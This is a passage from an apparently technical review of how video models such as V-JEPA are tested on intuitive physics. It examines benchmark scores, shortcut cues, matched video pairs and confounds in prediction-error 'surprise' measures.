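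Garrido and colleagues report that a fixed context of two frames lowers V-JEPA's scores only slightly. *Time-JEPA* (2026), which fine-tunes V-JEPA using physical measurements, also used two context frames throughout, but found that the original V-JEPA scored only 50.7% on GRASP. The fine-tuned model scored 57.8%. The two studies computed prediction error slightly differently, so the context length may not explain the whole difference from 66%. Still, the GRASP result seems to depend heavily on the details of the test.

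The IntPhys result is more reliable because it also held on the benchmark's private test set, which has 3,600 videos per property. V-JEPA Huge got less than 0.3% of comparisons wrong, while people's error rates ranged from 12.5% for permanence to 30% for continuity.

Models do worse when videos are scored one at a time, where chance is an error of 50%, than when they are compared. V-JEPA Huge had errors of 19 to 30%, somewhat better than people's 24 to 38%, when Garrido and colleagues used the highest surprise in each video instead of the average. When the violation happened behind a screen, its error rose to 28% for permanence and 44% for continuity (people's were 30% and 47%). The two ways of scoring differed most for V-JEPA Large. With averaged surprise, it got at most 3.5% of comparisons wrong when the violation was hidden, but its error on single videos was 39 to 43%.

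The surprise scores explain why pairs are so much easier. On the permanence videos, average surprise was about 0.57 for impossible events and 0.56 for possible ones. Within a pair, the typical difference was 0.008, about half the normal spread among the possible videos. The violation therefore adds a small amount to a score that mostly reflects how hard the scene is to predict. In IntPhys, a simulator aligns the two videos pixel by pixel, so almost everything else cancels out, and a small but consistent difference is enough for a 98% score.

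### One week of video and the question of innate knowledge

V-JEPA's standard training set combines short clips of human activities, clips of hands manipulating objects, and about 15 years of footage from online tutorials. Training on the tutorials alone worked best, while training on the manipulation clips alone left the model near chance. The masking method mattered less. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered the IntPhys score by about 5 points, and adding explicit training to predict the future lowered scores slightly. A small model with 115 million parameters still scored over 85%.

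The model still scored above 70% on every IntPhys property when it was trained on only 0.1% of the tutorials, or 128 hours of unique video. Garrido and colleagues took this as evidence that models don't need core knowledge, the innate or early-developing systems for reasoning about objects that many developmental psychologists attribute to infants. They think it is sufficient to learn by a general principle, predicting missing input in a learned representation space.

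The untrained networks support part of this argument. They scored about 51% on IntPhys, so the ability came from training and not from the architecture. But Garrido and colleagues kept the amount of computation fixed at the equivalent of 30 years of viewing, so the 128-hour model went through its footage about 2,000 times, which no infant does. The experiment shows that a machine can reach these scores without built-in object concepts, but not that infants learn without them. The result applies to intuitive physics only as far as IntPhys measures it.

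### The fall on IntPhys 2

In 2025, Bordes and colleagues tested V-JEPA, V-JEPA 2, VideoMAEv2, and NVIDIA's video generator Cosmos on their harder benchmark.

| 2025 results | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main split | IntPhys 2, held-out split |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.30% | 53.75% | 54.65% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.22% | 57.51% | 56.40% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.42% | 49.41% | 48.84% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.40% | 53.75% | 53.49% |
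| People | – | 96.44% | 92.44% |

V-JEPA's 53.75% is no better than luck, since the best of a dozen independent guessing runs on the main split's 506 pairs would average about 53.6%. V-JEPA 2 did somewhat better but scored almost 40 points below people. The multimodal language models of the time scored between 52% and 56%. The first column also complicates the claim that the learned representation space matters most. Cosmos, which Bordes and colleagues group with the pixel predictors, scored 85% on the first IntPhys, nearly as high as V-JEPA 2.

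Camera movement, the most obvious difference between the benchmarks, doesn't explain the drop, because holding the camera still doesn't restore the earlier scores. V-JEPA scored 50% on continuity and 52% on immutability with fixed cameras, and 57% and 56% with moving ones. V-JEPA 2 also did better with moving cameras on three of the four principles. The subsets are small and the scenes differ between the two conditions, so these results don't prove that camera movement helps.

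Visual clutter also does not seem to be the main problem. V-JEPA scored 52% on the easy scenes, with plain backgrounds and brightly coloured shapes, and 57% on the hard ones, with realistic objects. V-JEPA 2 scored 54% and 59%. There were only about 50 easy pairs, but if clutter had caused a 45-point fall, scores on the easy scenes should have recovered noticeably.

V-JEPA's drop on IntPhys 2 was partly predictable, because the benchmark adds tests of solidity, which V-JEPA had already failed elsewhere. But its score on continuity also fell sharply, even though both versions of IntPhys test continuity.

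Limited memory, the explanation Bordes and colleagues stress, fits more of the evidence, since objects stay hidden for longer in IntPhys 2. Garrido and colleagues had already noticed that V-JEPA usually did better with a short context and a long prediction. They suggested that the model can carry a visible red ball into its prediction more easily than it can recover one that appeared early in the context and then went out of sight. If so, V-JEPA was weak at keeping hidden objects in its representation even before IntPhys 2. Adding frames may not be enough, because most of the multimodal models did worse when Bordes and colleagues gave them more. One could test the memory explanation directly by rendering the same scenes with shorter hidden periods and checking whether the scores recover.

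The last explanation is that the old score depended on unusually clean videos. A difference of 0.008 is enough to rank two videos that match pixel by pixel, but the stray pixel differences between renderings in IntPhys 2 could easily obscure a difference that small. This explanation is compatible with the memory limit and would also account for the low scores on the easy, fixed-camera scenes. Under either explanation, the 98% score does not show a general grasp of object permanence.

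### Training on what infants see

Garrido and colleagues had proposed training on videos that resemble an infant's experience. Su and colleagues did so in December 2025, using SAYCam, which contains 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three children aged 6 to 32 months. The resulting V-JEPA model scored 50% on IntPhys 2, compared with 52% for V-JEPA 2, 54% for the 128-hour tutorial model, and 53% for a pixel predictor trained on SAYCam.

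Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of visual data may not be enough, and that models may also need data about an agent's own actions. Their experiment gives this idea only weak support. All four models scored near 50%, so the benchmark results can't show whether infant video is better or worse than tutorials. The models also had very different amounts of training. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) reports that the saved SAYCam model had processed about 470,000 short clips. The standard V-JEPA recipe involves about 276 million, nearly 600 times as many. At roughly two seconds per clip, the SAYCam model had processed about 260 hours of video, less than one full pass through its training data.

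Xu and Cai trained another V-JEPA model on BabyView, a larger set of about 868 hours of head-camera video, and tested it on simpler videos from Physical Concepts. An early version of the model ranked 66 of 150 pairs correctly, or 44%. The SAYCam model scored about 80% on the continuity pairs, compared with about 68% for a V-JEPA Huge model trained on two million videos. When Xu and Cai counted only the prediction error at the place and time of the violation, the SAYCam model's score fell to 54% and V-JEPA Huge's rose to 73%. So a model trained on infant video can pass an easier test, but its score may not come from detecting the impossible event.

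### Scores from 2026

Four newer multimodal models did no better than guessing on IntPhys 2. *PhysMRV* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asked them directly whether each video in the main split was plausible. Qwen3-VL scored 49.9%, Cosmos-Reason-2 50.1%, InternVL3.5 49.9% and LLaVA-OneVision-2 48.0%. LLaVA-OneVision-2 called most events plausible whatever the video showed. All four scores fall within the range expected from guessing on 1,012 videos, about 47% to 53%.

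Wang and colleagues then gave the models three related examples for each test video, retrieved from a bank of 3,482 labelled training videos, along with the relevant physical rules and a description of the events on screen. Qwen3-VL's score rose to 53.95% on IntPhys 2, and from 48.4% to 58.0% on GRASP. The larger gain on GRASP suggests that some errors occur because the model fails to apply a rule that the prompt can provide. The rules helped little on IntPhys 2, perhaps because the models had not extracted the hidden events from the video correctly. They received only one frame per second, which could be too few to show a brief violation.

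These models have public weights, and stronger proprietary ones might do better. The closest evidence on proprietary models comes from a different benchmark, Physion++, where the outcome depends on a hidden mechanical property such as friction. *PhysMind* (2026) reports results for matched pairs of videos in which the objects start in the same positions but the hidden property and the outcome differ. A model must get both videos right to pass a pair. GPT-5.5 passed 22.4% of pairs, compared with 22.9% for random guessing. Physion++ tests prediction rather than the ability to spot impossible events, so this result cannot substitute for an IntPhys 2 score.

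Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* accepts public submissions for the held-out split of IntPhys 2. A high score there would be more convincing than one on the main split, where developers can adjust their settings to fit the published answers. The human score is 92.44%. None of the 2026 studies discussed here tested the strongest proprietary models of late 2026 on IntPhys 2, so these studies don't show whether those models would pass.

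Probes trained on the benchmark's labels do a little better than surprise scores or direct questions, with accuracies of roughly 55 to 68% across the video models in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026). But the highest claimed score comes from networks that were never trained on video. In *GEOPHYS*, Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) used four image encoders, which turn each frame into a list of numbers. The lists from successive frames form a path, and the method labels the video with the more irregular path as impossible. For example, it measures changes in speed along the path for one encoder and sudden acceleration for another.

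Individually, the four encoders scored between 58.8% and 61.7% on IntPhys 2, slightly above V-JEPA 2's 57.5%. Choosing each network's best layer on IntPhys 2 itself raised these scores. Internò and colleagues report 77.5% for a majority vote of the four encoders, and 93.3% for a rule that follows whichever encoder gives the strongest signal.

The combined scores call for caution. If the four encoders made independent errors, a majority vote with ties broken at random would be right on only about 66% of pairs, so 77.5% requires their errors to complement one another unusually well. At least one of the four would be right on about 98% of pairs, but a user would not know which one. Relying on the encoder with the strongest signal could reach 93.3% only if that encoder were right on almost every pair that any of the four got right, although each encoder alone is wrong on about two pairs in five.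 Until someone reproduces that result with a combining rule fixed in advance, the single-encoder scores are the safer figures. Internò and colleagues claim only that violations in current benchmarks tend to disturb the path, not that the encoders represent physics.

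## Can video tests be passed from surface cues?

Each image encoder in *GEOPHYS* picked out the impossible video in about 60% of IntPhys 2 pairs without any training on video. Some test videos may therefore contain shortcut cues. Researchers look for such cues by withholding the information a test is supposed to require. If a model still scores well, the test does not require that information.

### How cues get into a test

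Surface cues can enter at any stage of building a test. Suppose a team films the ball and the wall, then makes the impossible videos by joining two recordings.

| Source of the cue | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Rendering or editing | The join changes the brightness slightly | Classify the videos from simple pixel statistics, such as the average change between frames |
| Timing | The impossible videos run half a second longer | Classify them by length alone |
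| Answer frequencies | "Yes" is the right answer to 70% of the questions | Always give the most common answer |
| Question wording | Only the right option mentions a wall | Give a model the text without the video |
| A telltale frame | The last frame shows the outcome | Give a model one frame |
| Order that doesn't matter | The question is whether a wall appears at all | Shuffle the frames |

The untrained networks that scored above chance on GRASP were a version of the pixel check.

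*Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied several of these checks to 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks, using up to 300 questions from each. It gave models more of each item in stages and counted a benchmark as broken at the first stage where a model came within five percentage points of the full-video score, which usually came from Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| What the models received | Benchmarks that first broke here |
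|---|---|
| Answer options only | 17 |
| Question and options | 13 |
| Other questions from the same benchmark as well | 5 |
| One frame, or written captions of the frames | 27 |
| Shuffled frames, or a tenth of the video | 15 |
| None of these was enough | 38 |

Some of the cues are in the wording of the answer options. In one question about a basketball shot, the four wrong options began "The player should" and gave a reason for the advice, while the right one began "The participant should" and gave no reason. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly on 240 of 300 items from that benchmark without seeing the question or the video; guessing among five options would get about 60. Of the benchmarks from 2025 and 2026, 34% could be exploited without any visual input, compared with 19% of older ones. Song and colleagues suspect that language models, which now write many of the questions, leave clues to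 the answer in the text. *TVBench* (2024) had already found that some questions in MVBench, a popular video benchmark, could be answered from the text alone, and that a single frame was enough to rule out some wrong options.

The checks also show how much of a score the known shortcuts leave unexplained. Suppose guessing scores 25%, the best shortcut scores 60% and a model with the whole video scores 80%. The shortcut accounts for 35 of the model's 55 points above chance, leaving 20. That gap rules out only the shortcuts that someone tested, as Song and colleagues emphasise, and a stronger model might find one that explains more of the score.

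Shuffling needs more careful interpretation than the other checks. On the 51 benchmarks where Song and colleagues completed the test, models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy when the frames were out of order. This undermines a benchmark that claims to test the order of events, but not every test of physics. In the wall example, one frame shows a wall behind the screen and a later one shows the ball on the far side. If the ball always starts on the left, a model can infer from those two frames, in either order, that the ball passed through the wall, but it still needs to know that walls stop balls.

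The shuffling result for IntPhys 2 is uninformative for a different reason. The model was already near chance, so shuffling the frames could hardly lower its accuracy, which was about 57% with the frames in order and 58% with them shuffled. A text-only model correctly answered 88% of the IntPhys 2 questions that Song and colleagues analysed as errors of the video model, although both models were near chance overall. One explanation is that each model tended to give the same answer regardless of the question, and the two models favoured opposite answers.

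Overall scores can also hide differences between questions. *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026) therefore labels each question by the least information GPT-4o needed to answer it: no frames, one frame, shuffled frames or ordered frames. GPT-4o had to answer correctly five times out of five, with the options reordered each time, so a lucky guess was unlikely to count. Testing people can help rule out the possibility that the altered videos are confusing. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), five students always chose "cannot determine" when the video was blank, and scored 94.9% on reordered clips.

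### MVPBench and the two-answer rule

A benchmark can also be designed to keep shortcuts from raising scores. Krojer, Komeili and colleagues (2025), in *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs*, paired each video with a nearly identical one and asked the same question about both, with a different correct answer for each. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both videos. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), which trains probes on the same pairs, calls this measure pair consistency. Pair consistency is stricter than the pairwise accuracy used for surprise scores, which only requires a model to rank the two videos.

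Suppose a test has 100 pairs of videos and asks of each video whether a ball will come out from behind a screen. The space behind the screen is empty in one video of each pair and contains a wall in the other. A model passes a pair only if it answers correctly for both videos. A model that ignores the difference gives the same answer for both, so it answers 100 of the 200 questions correctly but passes no pairs. A model that guesses at random also answers half the questions correctly on average, but it passes about a quarter of the pairs.

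| Behaviour over 100 pairs | Single answers correct | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to both videos every time | 50% | 0% |
| A coin toss for every video | 50% | 25% |
| Detects the difference in 40 pairs, gives the same answer twice in the other 60 | 70% | 40% |
| Detects the difference in 20 pairs, tosses a coin in the other 80 | 60% | 40% |

A fixed bias towards one answer can inflate scores in practice. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?* (2025) found that accuracy on single claims could look high because a model recognised false claims but failed on true ones. Requiring the model to judge both true and false claims correctly exposed its bias towards "false".

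MVPBench contains about 55,000 questions on videos from nine existing sources. Its intuitive-physics part reuses material from IntPhys, InfLevel, GRASP and CLEVRER, a set of simulated collisions. That part makes up about 22% of the questions, while nearly half show a robot handling objects, so the total score covers much more than possible and impossible events. Meta FAIR says the videos were paired automatically. According to a consultancy's summary, *Enterprise AI Analysis of 'A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark'*, the team selected suitable videos by hand, matched them automatically, and then removed pairs that a model could solve from a single frame.

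In June 2025, the best open-source model passed 40.2% of the pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing and 92.9% for people. Requiring correct answers for both videos in a pair could have lowered that model's score by up to 30 percentage points. If it got one video right in every pair it failed, its accuracy on single questions would have been 40.2 + 59.8/2 = 70.1%. By the same calculation, the rule lowered people's score by less than 4 points, so it mainly penalises systems that often get only one video in a pair right.

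The model that scored 40.2% could have understood about 40% of the pairs if it gave the same answer to both videos in the rest, or about 20% if it guessed on the rest, as the last two rows of the table show. Publishing how often a model gave the same answer to both videos would help distinguish these cases.

*TimeBlind* (2026), a later benchmark, controls the contents of its videos more tightly. The two videos in each pair have the same static content and differ only in how events unfold over time. A second question reverses the answers, so a preference for one answer does not help. *TimeBlind* tested more than 20 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. As of February 2026, the best model correctly distinguished the two videos in 48.2% of cases, compared with 98.2% for people.

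### CLEVRER's hidden easy questions

*CLEVRER* shows that a question can seem to require a world model when the video already contains the answer. Yi, Gan and colleagues (2019) designed the benchmark to test causal reasoning, using 20,000 synthetic videos of colliding objects and more than 300,000 questions. *Think before You Simulate* (2025) explains the four question types: descriptive questions about visible features and events, explanatory questions about causes, predictive questions about collisions after the video ends, and counterfactual questions about what would happen if an object were removed. The models of 2019 did well on descriptive questions and poorly on the other three types, which seemed to confirm that those types required causal reasoning.

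*Beyond Perceptual Shortcuts* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) identifies a shortcut in the counterfactual questions. In one video, a green cube keeps a yellow cylinder from hitting a metal sphere. To tell whether the cylinder would hit the sphere without the cube, a model must work out an event that never happened. Another answer option concerns a purple sphere that never touches the metal one, with or without the cube. A model can reject that option using only what happens in the original video, ignoring the words "if the cube is removed".

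Using CLEVRER's collision records, Wu and colleagues classified 74% of the counterfactual training questions, and 11,524 of the 12,748 in the validation set, as answerable from the observed collisions alone. A system that recognised every collision but could not work out the effect of removing an object would therefore score about 90% on the validation questions. The low scores of 2019 are consistent with this, because the shortcut requires reliable collision recognition. As models' perception improved, a rising counterfactual score became weaker evidence of counterfactual reasoning.

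Wu and colleagues also report that training can strengthen the shortcut. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 1,000 CLEVRER samples using reinforcement learning. Its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 63.1% on the questions that require inference, but held steady or rose on the easy ones. Fewer than a tenth of the validation questions require inference, so this fall would lower overall accuracy by only about one point, and a slight improvement on the easy questions would offset it.

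This training effect is less certain than the count of easy questions. In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) started from a model of the same size and saw no such drop when they trained only a small set of added weights, so the damage may depend on the training method.

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy also checked more directly whether models use the relevant part of a video. They trained small models to identify the frames and regions that supported each answer. They then reran the models with those regions blacked out, and again with boxes of the same size blacked out elsewhere in the same frames. On CLEVRER, hiding the cited regions changed 9.7% of correct answers to wrong ones, compared with 4.5% for the other boxes. On NExT-QA, a benchmark of everyday videos, the figures were 2.3% and 2.1%, even though the cited boxes usually contained the right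 object.

Most answers stayed the same after masking partly because the object remained visible in other frames. When Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy hid the named object throughout the NExT-QA videos, 10.2% of correct answers changed, compared with 5.5% in the control. The CLEVRER answers therefore depended somewhat on the right regions. But this result can't show whether a model simulates the scene without the cube or uses what the cube did in the original video.

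### Judging generated video

Video generators produce impossible events unprompted, and *Physion-Eval* (2026) uses their output to test whether multimodal models can spot physical errors. In its tests, ordinary viewers readily noticed physical glitches in videos from leading generators, while leading multimodal models largely missed them. The benchmark contains 10,990 expert explanations of what goes wrong, with the time of each glitch.

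In any test that compares generated clips with real ones, a system may score well by detecting which clips are generated. Suppose the test has 100 real clips and 100 generated ones, and 90 of the generated clips contain an impossible event. A system that detects only the odd textures of generated video, and calls every generated clip impossible and every real clip possible, would be right 190 times out of 200. It would score 95% without judging whether any event was physically possible. To rule out this strategy, a tester needs possible and impossible clips from the same source.

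The AI company Reka released *PhysicalRealismBench-U* in 2026. Reka rendered 600 pairs of videos in a simulator, with one video in each pair showing a single physical violation, such as an object vanishing, hovering, changing shape or passing through another. A further 100 videos show an object passing normally behind an occluder, to catch models that report violations where there are none.

Reka has published a different criticism of *Physion-Eval*, which is that the automatic scoring of models ignores the details in the experts' notes: the law broken, the object and the time. A model can therefore correctly say that a video contains a violation without having detected what it is. Reka gives credit for a violation only if the model identifies its type, the object and the frames. It reports an F1 score, which is 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms). Ordinary accuracy would be misleading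 because a model answers six questions per video, and the correct answer is "yes" to at most one of them. Always answering "no" would be about 92% accurate but have an F1 of zero. The best model, GPT-5.5, had an F1 of 60.1%.

Reka also found models relying on surface heuristics. When an object vanished near the edge of the picture, models often answered that it had left the scene, even if it had been standing still. In another test, Reka printed a random number on each of 120 frames. Gemini 3.1 Pro read back 72% of the numbers from the video, but all of them when it received the frames as separate images. When the numbers were consecutive instead of random, it got all of them from the video too. Gemini apparently skipped frames and filled in the missing numbers from the pattern.

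These weaknesses matter beyond the benchmarks because researchers also use multimodal models to select generated videos. For example, *Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling* (2026) asks a model to rate physical plausibility as 1 or 0. It separately evaluates the selected videos on Physics-IQ Verified, which compares them with recordings of real experiments.

### The Physics-IQ audit

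*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2026) introduces the original Physics-IQ and describes it as solvable only with a deep understanding of physics. It covers 66 experiments, such as falling dominoes, filmed from three angles. A generator receives the start of a scene, usually with a text description, and produces the next five seconds. Three of the four measures compare where, when or how strongly movement occurs in the generated and real videos, and the fourth compares pixels directly. The team filmed every experiment twice because real runs differ from each other, and even a perfect generator should not have to match a real run more closely than a second real run does.

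These measures count any change between frames as movement, even if it isn't part of the experiment. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found movement unrelated to the physical effect in 59 of the 198 reference videos. Some of it came from the apparatus, such as a turning platform, and some was accidental. They also judged 69 of the text descriptions unclear, and 20 videos had both problems. They report refining 57.6% of the samples, although these counts add up to 108 videos, or 54.5%. Two of the original benchmark's authors advised the audit.

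An unclear description can make a generator fail for reasons unrelated to physics. In one scene, a tennis ball rolls out of a pipe towards a rubber duck. The original text did not indicate the ball's speed, and in one generated video the ball stopped before it reached the duck, as a slow ball might well do. The new text states that the ball hits the duck. This removes the ambiguity but also reveals part of the outcome, so the generator only has to predict the effects of the impact.

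Rädsch and colleagues removed the unrelated movement, rewrote the prompts and gave every video equal weight in the score. Then they compared how six generators ranked under the old and new procedures. Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third, and P-Video from fourth to last. Four of the 15 pairs changed order, which corresponds to the reported rank correlation of 0.46 (1 would mean no change). Repeated runs under the same procedure agreed much more closely, with correlations above 0.9, so the reordering is unlikely to be due to chance.

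The new weighting did not affect the ranking. Removing movement unrelated to the experiment lowered every generator's score, and Wan 2.2's the most, which suggests that part of its lead came from matching that movement. Better prompts helped Sora 2 the most, largely by stopping unwanted camera motion, so the original benchmark partly measured how well each generator followed a particular style of prompt.

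### What matched pairs cannot rule out

Matching removes only the cues that both videos share. A program that compares frames, like the rules that could pass the first IntPhys, can still detect an object vanishing in plain view. Asking for the object and the frame, as Reka does, would not rule out such a program, because the sudden change reveals both. Hiding the violation behind an occluder helps, though unusual motion before or after it may still raise a surprise score.

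Video pairs also test only the contrast their designers chose. A model that matches edges and has an extra rule for walls would pass every pair that compares a wall with an empty space. When a benchmark reuses existing videos, as MVPBench does, a model may already have been trained on those videos and their published answers. Pairing cannot reveal this, because a model that has memorised both answers passes the pair.

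Failing a pair doesn't show that a model lacks the relevant physics, either. Reka gave several models videos in which an object sometimes started moving without a cause, along with text listing each object's position in every frame. Claude Opus 4.8's F1 score rose by 141% with the text, although the video already contained the same information. Much of the model's difficulty with that task therefore lay in extracting the positions from the video.

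## Does a high prediction error mean the model noticed a violation?

Researchers test V-JEPA on physics by comparing its prediction errors on pairs of videos, not by asking it questions. It gets credit for a pair when its error is higher for the impossible video. Su and colleagues state the assumption behind this rule, which is that possible videos should produce lower surprise scores than impossible ones if a model's predictions capture real physics. But the rule uses the converse, treating lower scores for possible videos as evidence that the model grasps physics. That inference fails if something else makes the possible video easier to predict.

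### What goes into a surprise score

For each stretch of video, the surprise score is

S = d(p(context), target)

The context is the model's internal representation of the frames it has received, the target is its representation of the frames that follow, p is its predictor, and d is a distance. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) point out in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* that S measures how hard the target is to predict. A physical violation can raise S, but so can appearance, static content, motion or ordinary model error.

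Motion noticeably affects the scores. In a pilot with ten videos of interacting objects, Hristov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between a segment's score and its average pixel change between frames. Possible events can also be hard to predict. V-JEPA's error jumps when a new object enters the picture, because nothing in the context indicates that it will appear. Garrido and colleagues used the lowest error across several context lengths, partly to filter out such jumps.

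A model's surprise score also depends on the choice of d and of the target. Bordes and colleagues tested NVIDIA's Cosmos on the first IntPhys. It performed at chance when they compared predicted pixels with actual ones, but the same model reached about 85% when they compared internal representations.

Matched pairs remove only some of these influences. Suppose each video's score is its ordinary difficulty D, plus an amount V if the video contains a violation. The difference within a pair is then

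S(impossible) − S(possible) = V + (D_impossible − D_possible)

Comparing the prediction errors for a possible and an impossible video cancels the effect of whatever the two videos share. But their outcomes have to differ, and one outcome may be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to physics. If a ball vanishes, for example, the scene is plainer without it, so the impossible video may be easier to predict.

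### Likelihood scores for video generators

Many video generators start from a text prompt and random noise, with no earlier frames to serve as context. Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025), in *LikePhys*, therefore use a score based on how these models, called diffusion models, learn. During training, the network receives a video with noise mixed in and has to estimate the noise. The test does the same with a finished video x. It adds known noise ε at ten different levels t, which gives noisy versions x_t, and averages the error of the network's estimate ε_θ:

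L(x) = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

A video that fits what the model has learned should be easier to separate from the noise, so a low L serves as a proxy for high likelihood. Both videos in a pair get the same noise and the same prompt. The Plausibility Preference Error is the share of comparisons in which the possible video's L is at least as high as the impossible video's. A perfect model would score 0%, and guessing would score 50%. *PhiZero* (2026) applies the same kind of comparison to IntPhys 2.

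Apart from a constant, L is an upper bound on the negative log of the probability the model assigns to the video. If one number is at most 5 and another is at most 6, the first could still be larger. So a lower L suggests, but doesn't guarantee, that the model assigns the video a higher probability.

*LikePhys* has 12 simulated scenarios involving solid objects, cloth, fluids and shadows, each in ten variations. In October 2025, the average errors of 12 generators ranged from 43.6% for Hunyuan T2V to 60.8% for AnimateDiff. Errors on individual scenarios varied more widely. CogVideoX-5B averaged 49.8%, close to chance, but its error was 23% on one shadow scenario and 83% on one in which an object hits a pyramid. Eight of the 12 generators preferred the impossible version of a waving cloth in more than three quarters of comparisons. A model that knew nothing about cloth should be wrong about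 half the time, so these generators must have been responding to some other difference between the videos.

Yuan and colleagues suggest a simplicity bias, meaning that some impossible interactions look easier to model than the possible ones. Research on still images supports this. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) used several kinds of network to estimate the probability density of each image in a standard set of small photographs, then ranked the images by those estimates. Smooth, plain images ranked higher than busy ones. For a diffusion model, the ranking had a correlation of 0.76 with how well each image compressed as a JPEG. Two other kinds of network produced much the same ranking even after training on a single, very complex image, so the preference does not come from having many simple training pictures. One network, DINOv2, was an exception. If the bias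 carries over to video, an impossible event that simplifies the picture will tend to lower the prediction error when it should raise it.

The error rate in *LikePhys* partly tracks human judgments of physical correctness when it is used to compare whole models. Yuan and colleagues asked people to rate the physical correctness of the generators' videos, and the ranking from those ratings had a Kendall correlation of 0.44 with the ranking by error rate. If there are no ties, the two rankings agree on the order of about 72% of pairs of generators. Three automatic judges matched the human ranking less closely. The error rate was also almost unrelated to aesthetic quality, so it does not simply favor generators whose videos look good.

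### A ball that stops and a ball that falls

Hristov and colleagues varied the outcome of an event independently of whether it was physically possible. In their simulated videos, a ball drops towards a small platform that is either solid or split by a gap. The ball then either stops at the platform's height or keeps falling to a lower surface. Stopping is possible only when the platform is solid, and falling further is possible only when there is a gap.

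The test used 256 rendered versions of this scene, with different ball sizes, positions, colours and cameras. The giant version of V-JEPA 2 received the first second of each video, before the ball reaches the platform, and predicted the next three seconds. With the same settings, the stopping and falling videos begin with identical frames, so the model makes the same prediction for both. The scores differ only because the prediction is closer to one outcome than to the other.

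Stopping had the higher average error in both settings.

| | Solid platform | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Possible outcome | Ball stops | Ball falls |
| Impossible outcome | Ball falls through | Ball stops in mid-air |
| Impossible minus possible error | −0.0067 | +0.0069 |
| Possible videos flagged as impossible | 100% | 37.9% |
| Impossible videos missed | 45.7% | 0.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 27.1% | 80.7% |

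The two differences give a rough estimate of each influence. Let T be the extra error for stopping and V the extra error for an impossible event. On the platform, the impossible ball falls and the possible one stops, so the difference is V − T. Over the gap, it is V + T. Adding the two measured differences and halving the result gives V ≈ 0.0001, while subtracting the first from the second and halving gives T ≈ 0.0068. Whether the ball stopped or fell therefore affected the error roughly 80 times as much as whether the event was possible. For the videos in which Hristov and colleagues shifted the colours throughout, the same calculation gives a V of about −0.0002, so there is no sign of a stable reaction to the violation. Bogartz and colleagues used similar arithmetic to separate impossibility from familiarity in infants' looking times.

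This calculation assumes that the two influences add together and that stopping is equally hard to predict in both settings. The second assumption may not hold exactly, because shadows and the look of the platform differ between the settings. But if lawfulness had a large enough effect to matter, the difference should have been positive in both columns.

The lower half of the table comes from a test on single videos. Hristov and colleagues used 24 separate scenes to choose one error threshold, then flagged every video at or above it as impossible. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of possible videos that pass and the share of impossible videos that are flagged. For the platform videos, it is (0 + 54.3)/2, or about 27.1%, far worse than guessing. Over both settings it is 53.9%, slightly but reliably above chance. The threshold flagged about 69% of the possible videos, including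 every one in which a ball came to rest on the solid platform.

A randomly chosen impossible video had a higher score than a randomly chosen possible one about 88% of the time over the gap, but 8% of the time on the platform. A benchmark that contained only the gap could easily have misled readers into concluding that V-JEPA 2 knows that objects need support.

One simple explanation is that V-JEPA 2 predicts that a falling ball will keep falling, whatever lies beneath it. That would be a surface heuristic like the edge-matcher's. Another explanation is that frames showing the stopped ball are harder to predict for visual reasons. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it covers only one kind of scene. It also doesn't show whether V-JEPA 2 holds physical information that the score doesn't reflect. Researchers have to use probes to test for that.

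### Still frames and changed colours

A video in which nothing happens should contain nothing surprising. Hristov and colleagues used 192 videos from Physion++ to test whether the smaller V-JEPA 2 Large has low prediction error when nothing moves. They cut each video into 16-frame windows and made three frozen versions of each window by repeating its first, middle or last frame. The frozen versions had higher average errors than the originals. On average, about 84% of the windows in a video had errors no higher than the average for their frozen versions.

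Frozen windows can score high even though they contain no event, so a peak in the score cannot by itself locate a violation. The result doesn't show that motion lowers the error, because real footage is rarely perfectly still and the unusual input could itself have raised the error.

Hristov and colleagues found that shifting the hue of a whole window by about 30 degrees unexpectedly lowered the average error by 0.0031, and darkening the whole window lowered it by 0.0027. When they changed only the last four frames, the average error did not clearly rise or fall, even though this version resembles a physical violation, because objects do not suddenly change colour.

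The sudden change may have had little effect because, in this version of the score, the encoder processes all 16 frames before the tester selects the context, so information about the last frames can leak into the prediction. This problem does not affect the main result, because the model received only the opening frames in the experiment with the falling ball. A pilot with eight scenes also withheld the later frames. In that pilot, Hristov and colleagues could not tell apart the increases in error from changing an object's hue by 180 degrees and from moving the object upwards by half its diameter. Models that also receive an agent's actions may separate the two kinds of change better. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) reports that, in one such model, an object's sudden jump produced 3 to 7.5 times the error of a colour change.

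### Flipped and reversed videos

In *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, Grace Hu, Nancy Kanwisher and RT Pramod of MIT tried to separate physical violations from the unusual motion that often comes with them. They flipped whole videos from GRASP and IntPhys left to right, flipped them upside down, or played them backwards. They say all three changes preserve the statistics of motion, but only some break the physics.

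| Change | Physics afterwards | V-JEPA on GRASP | V-JEPA on IntPhys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-right flip | Still possible | No surprise | Surprise |
| Upside-down flip | Impossible where gravity matters | Surprise | No surprise |
| Reversal | Impossible where gravity or momentum matters | Surprise | No surprise |

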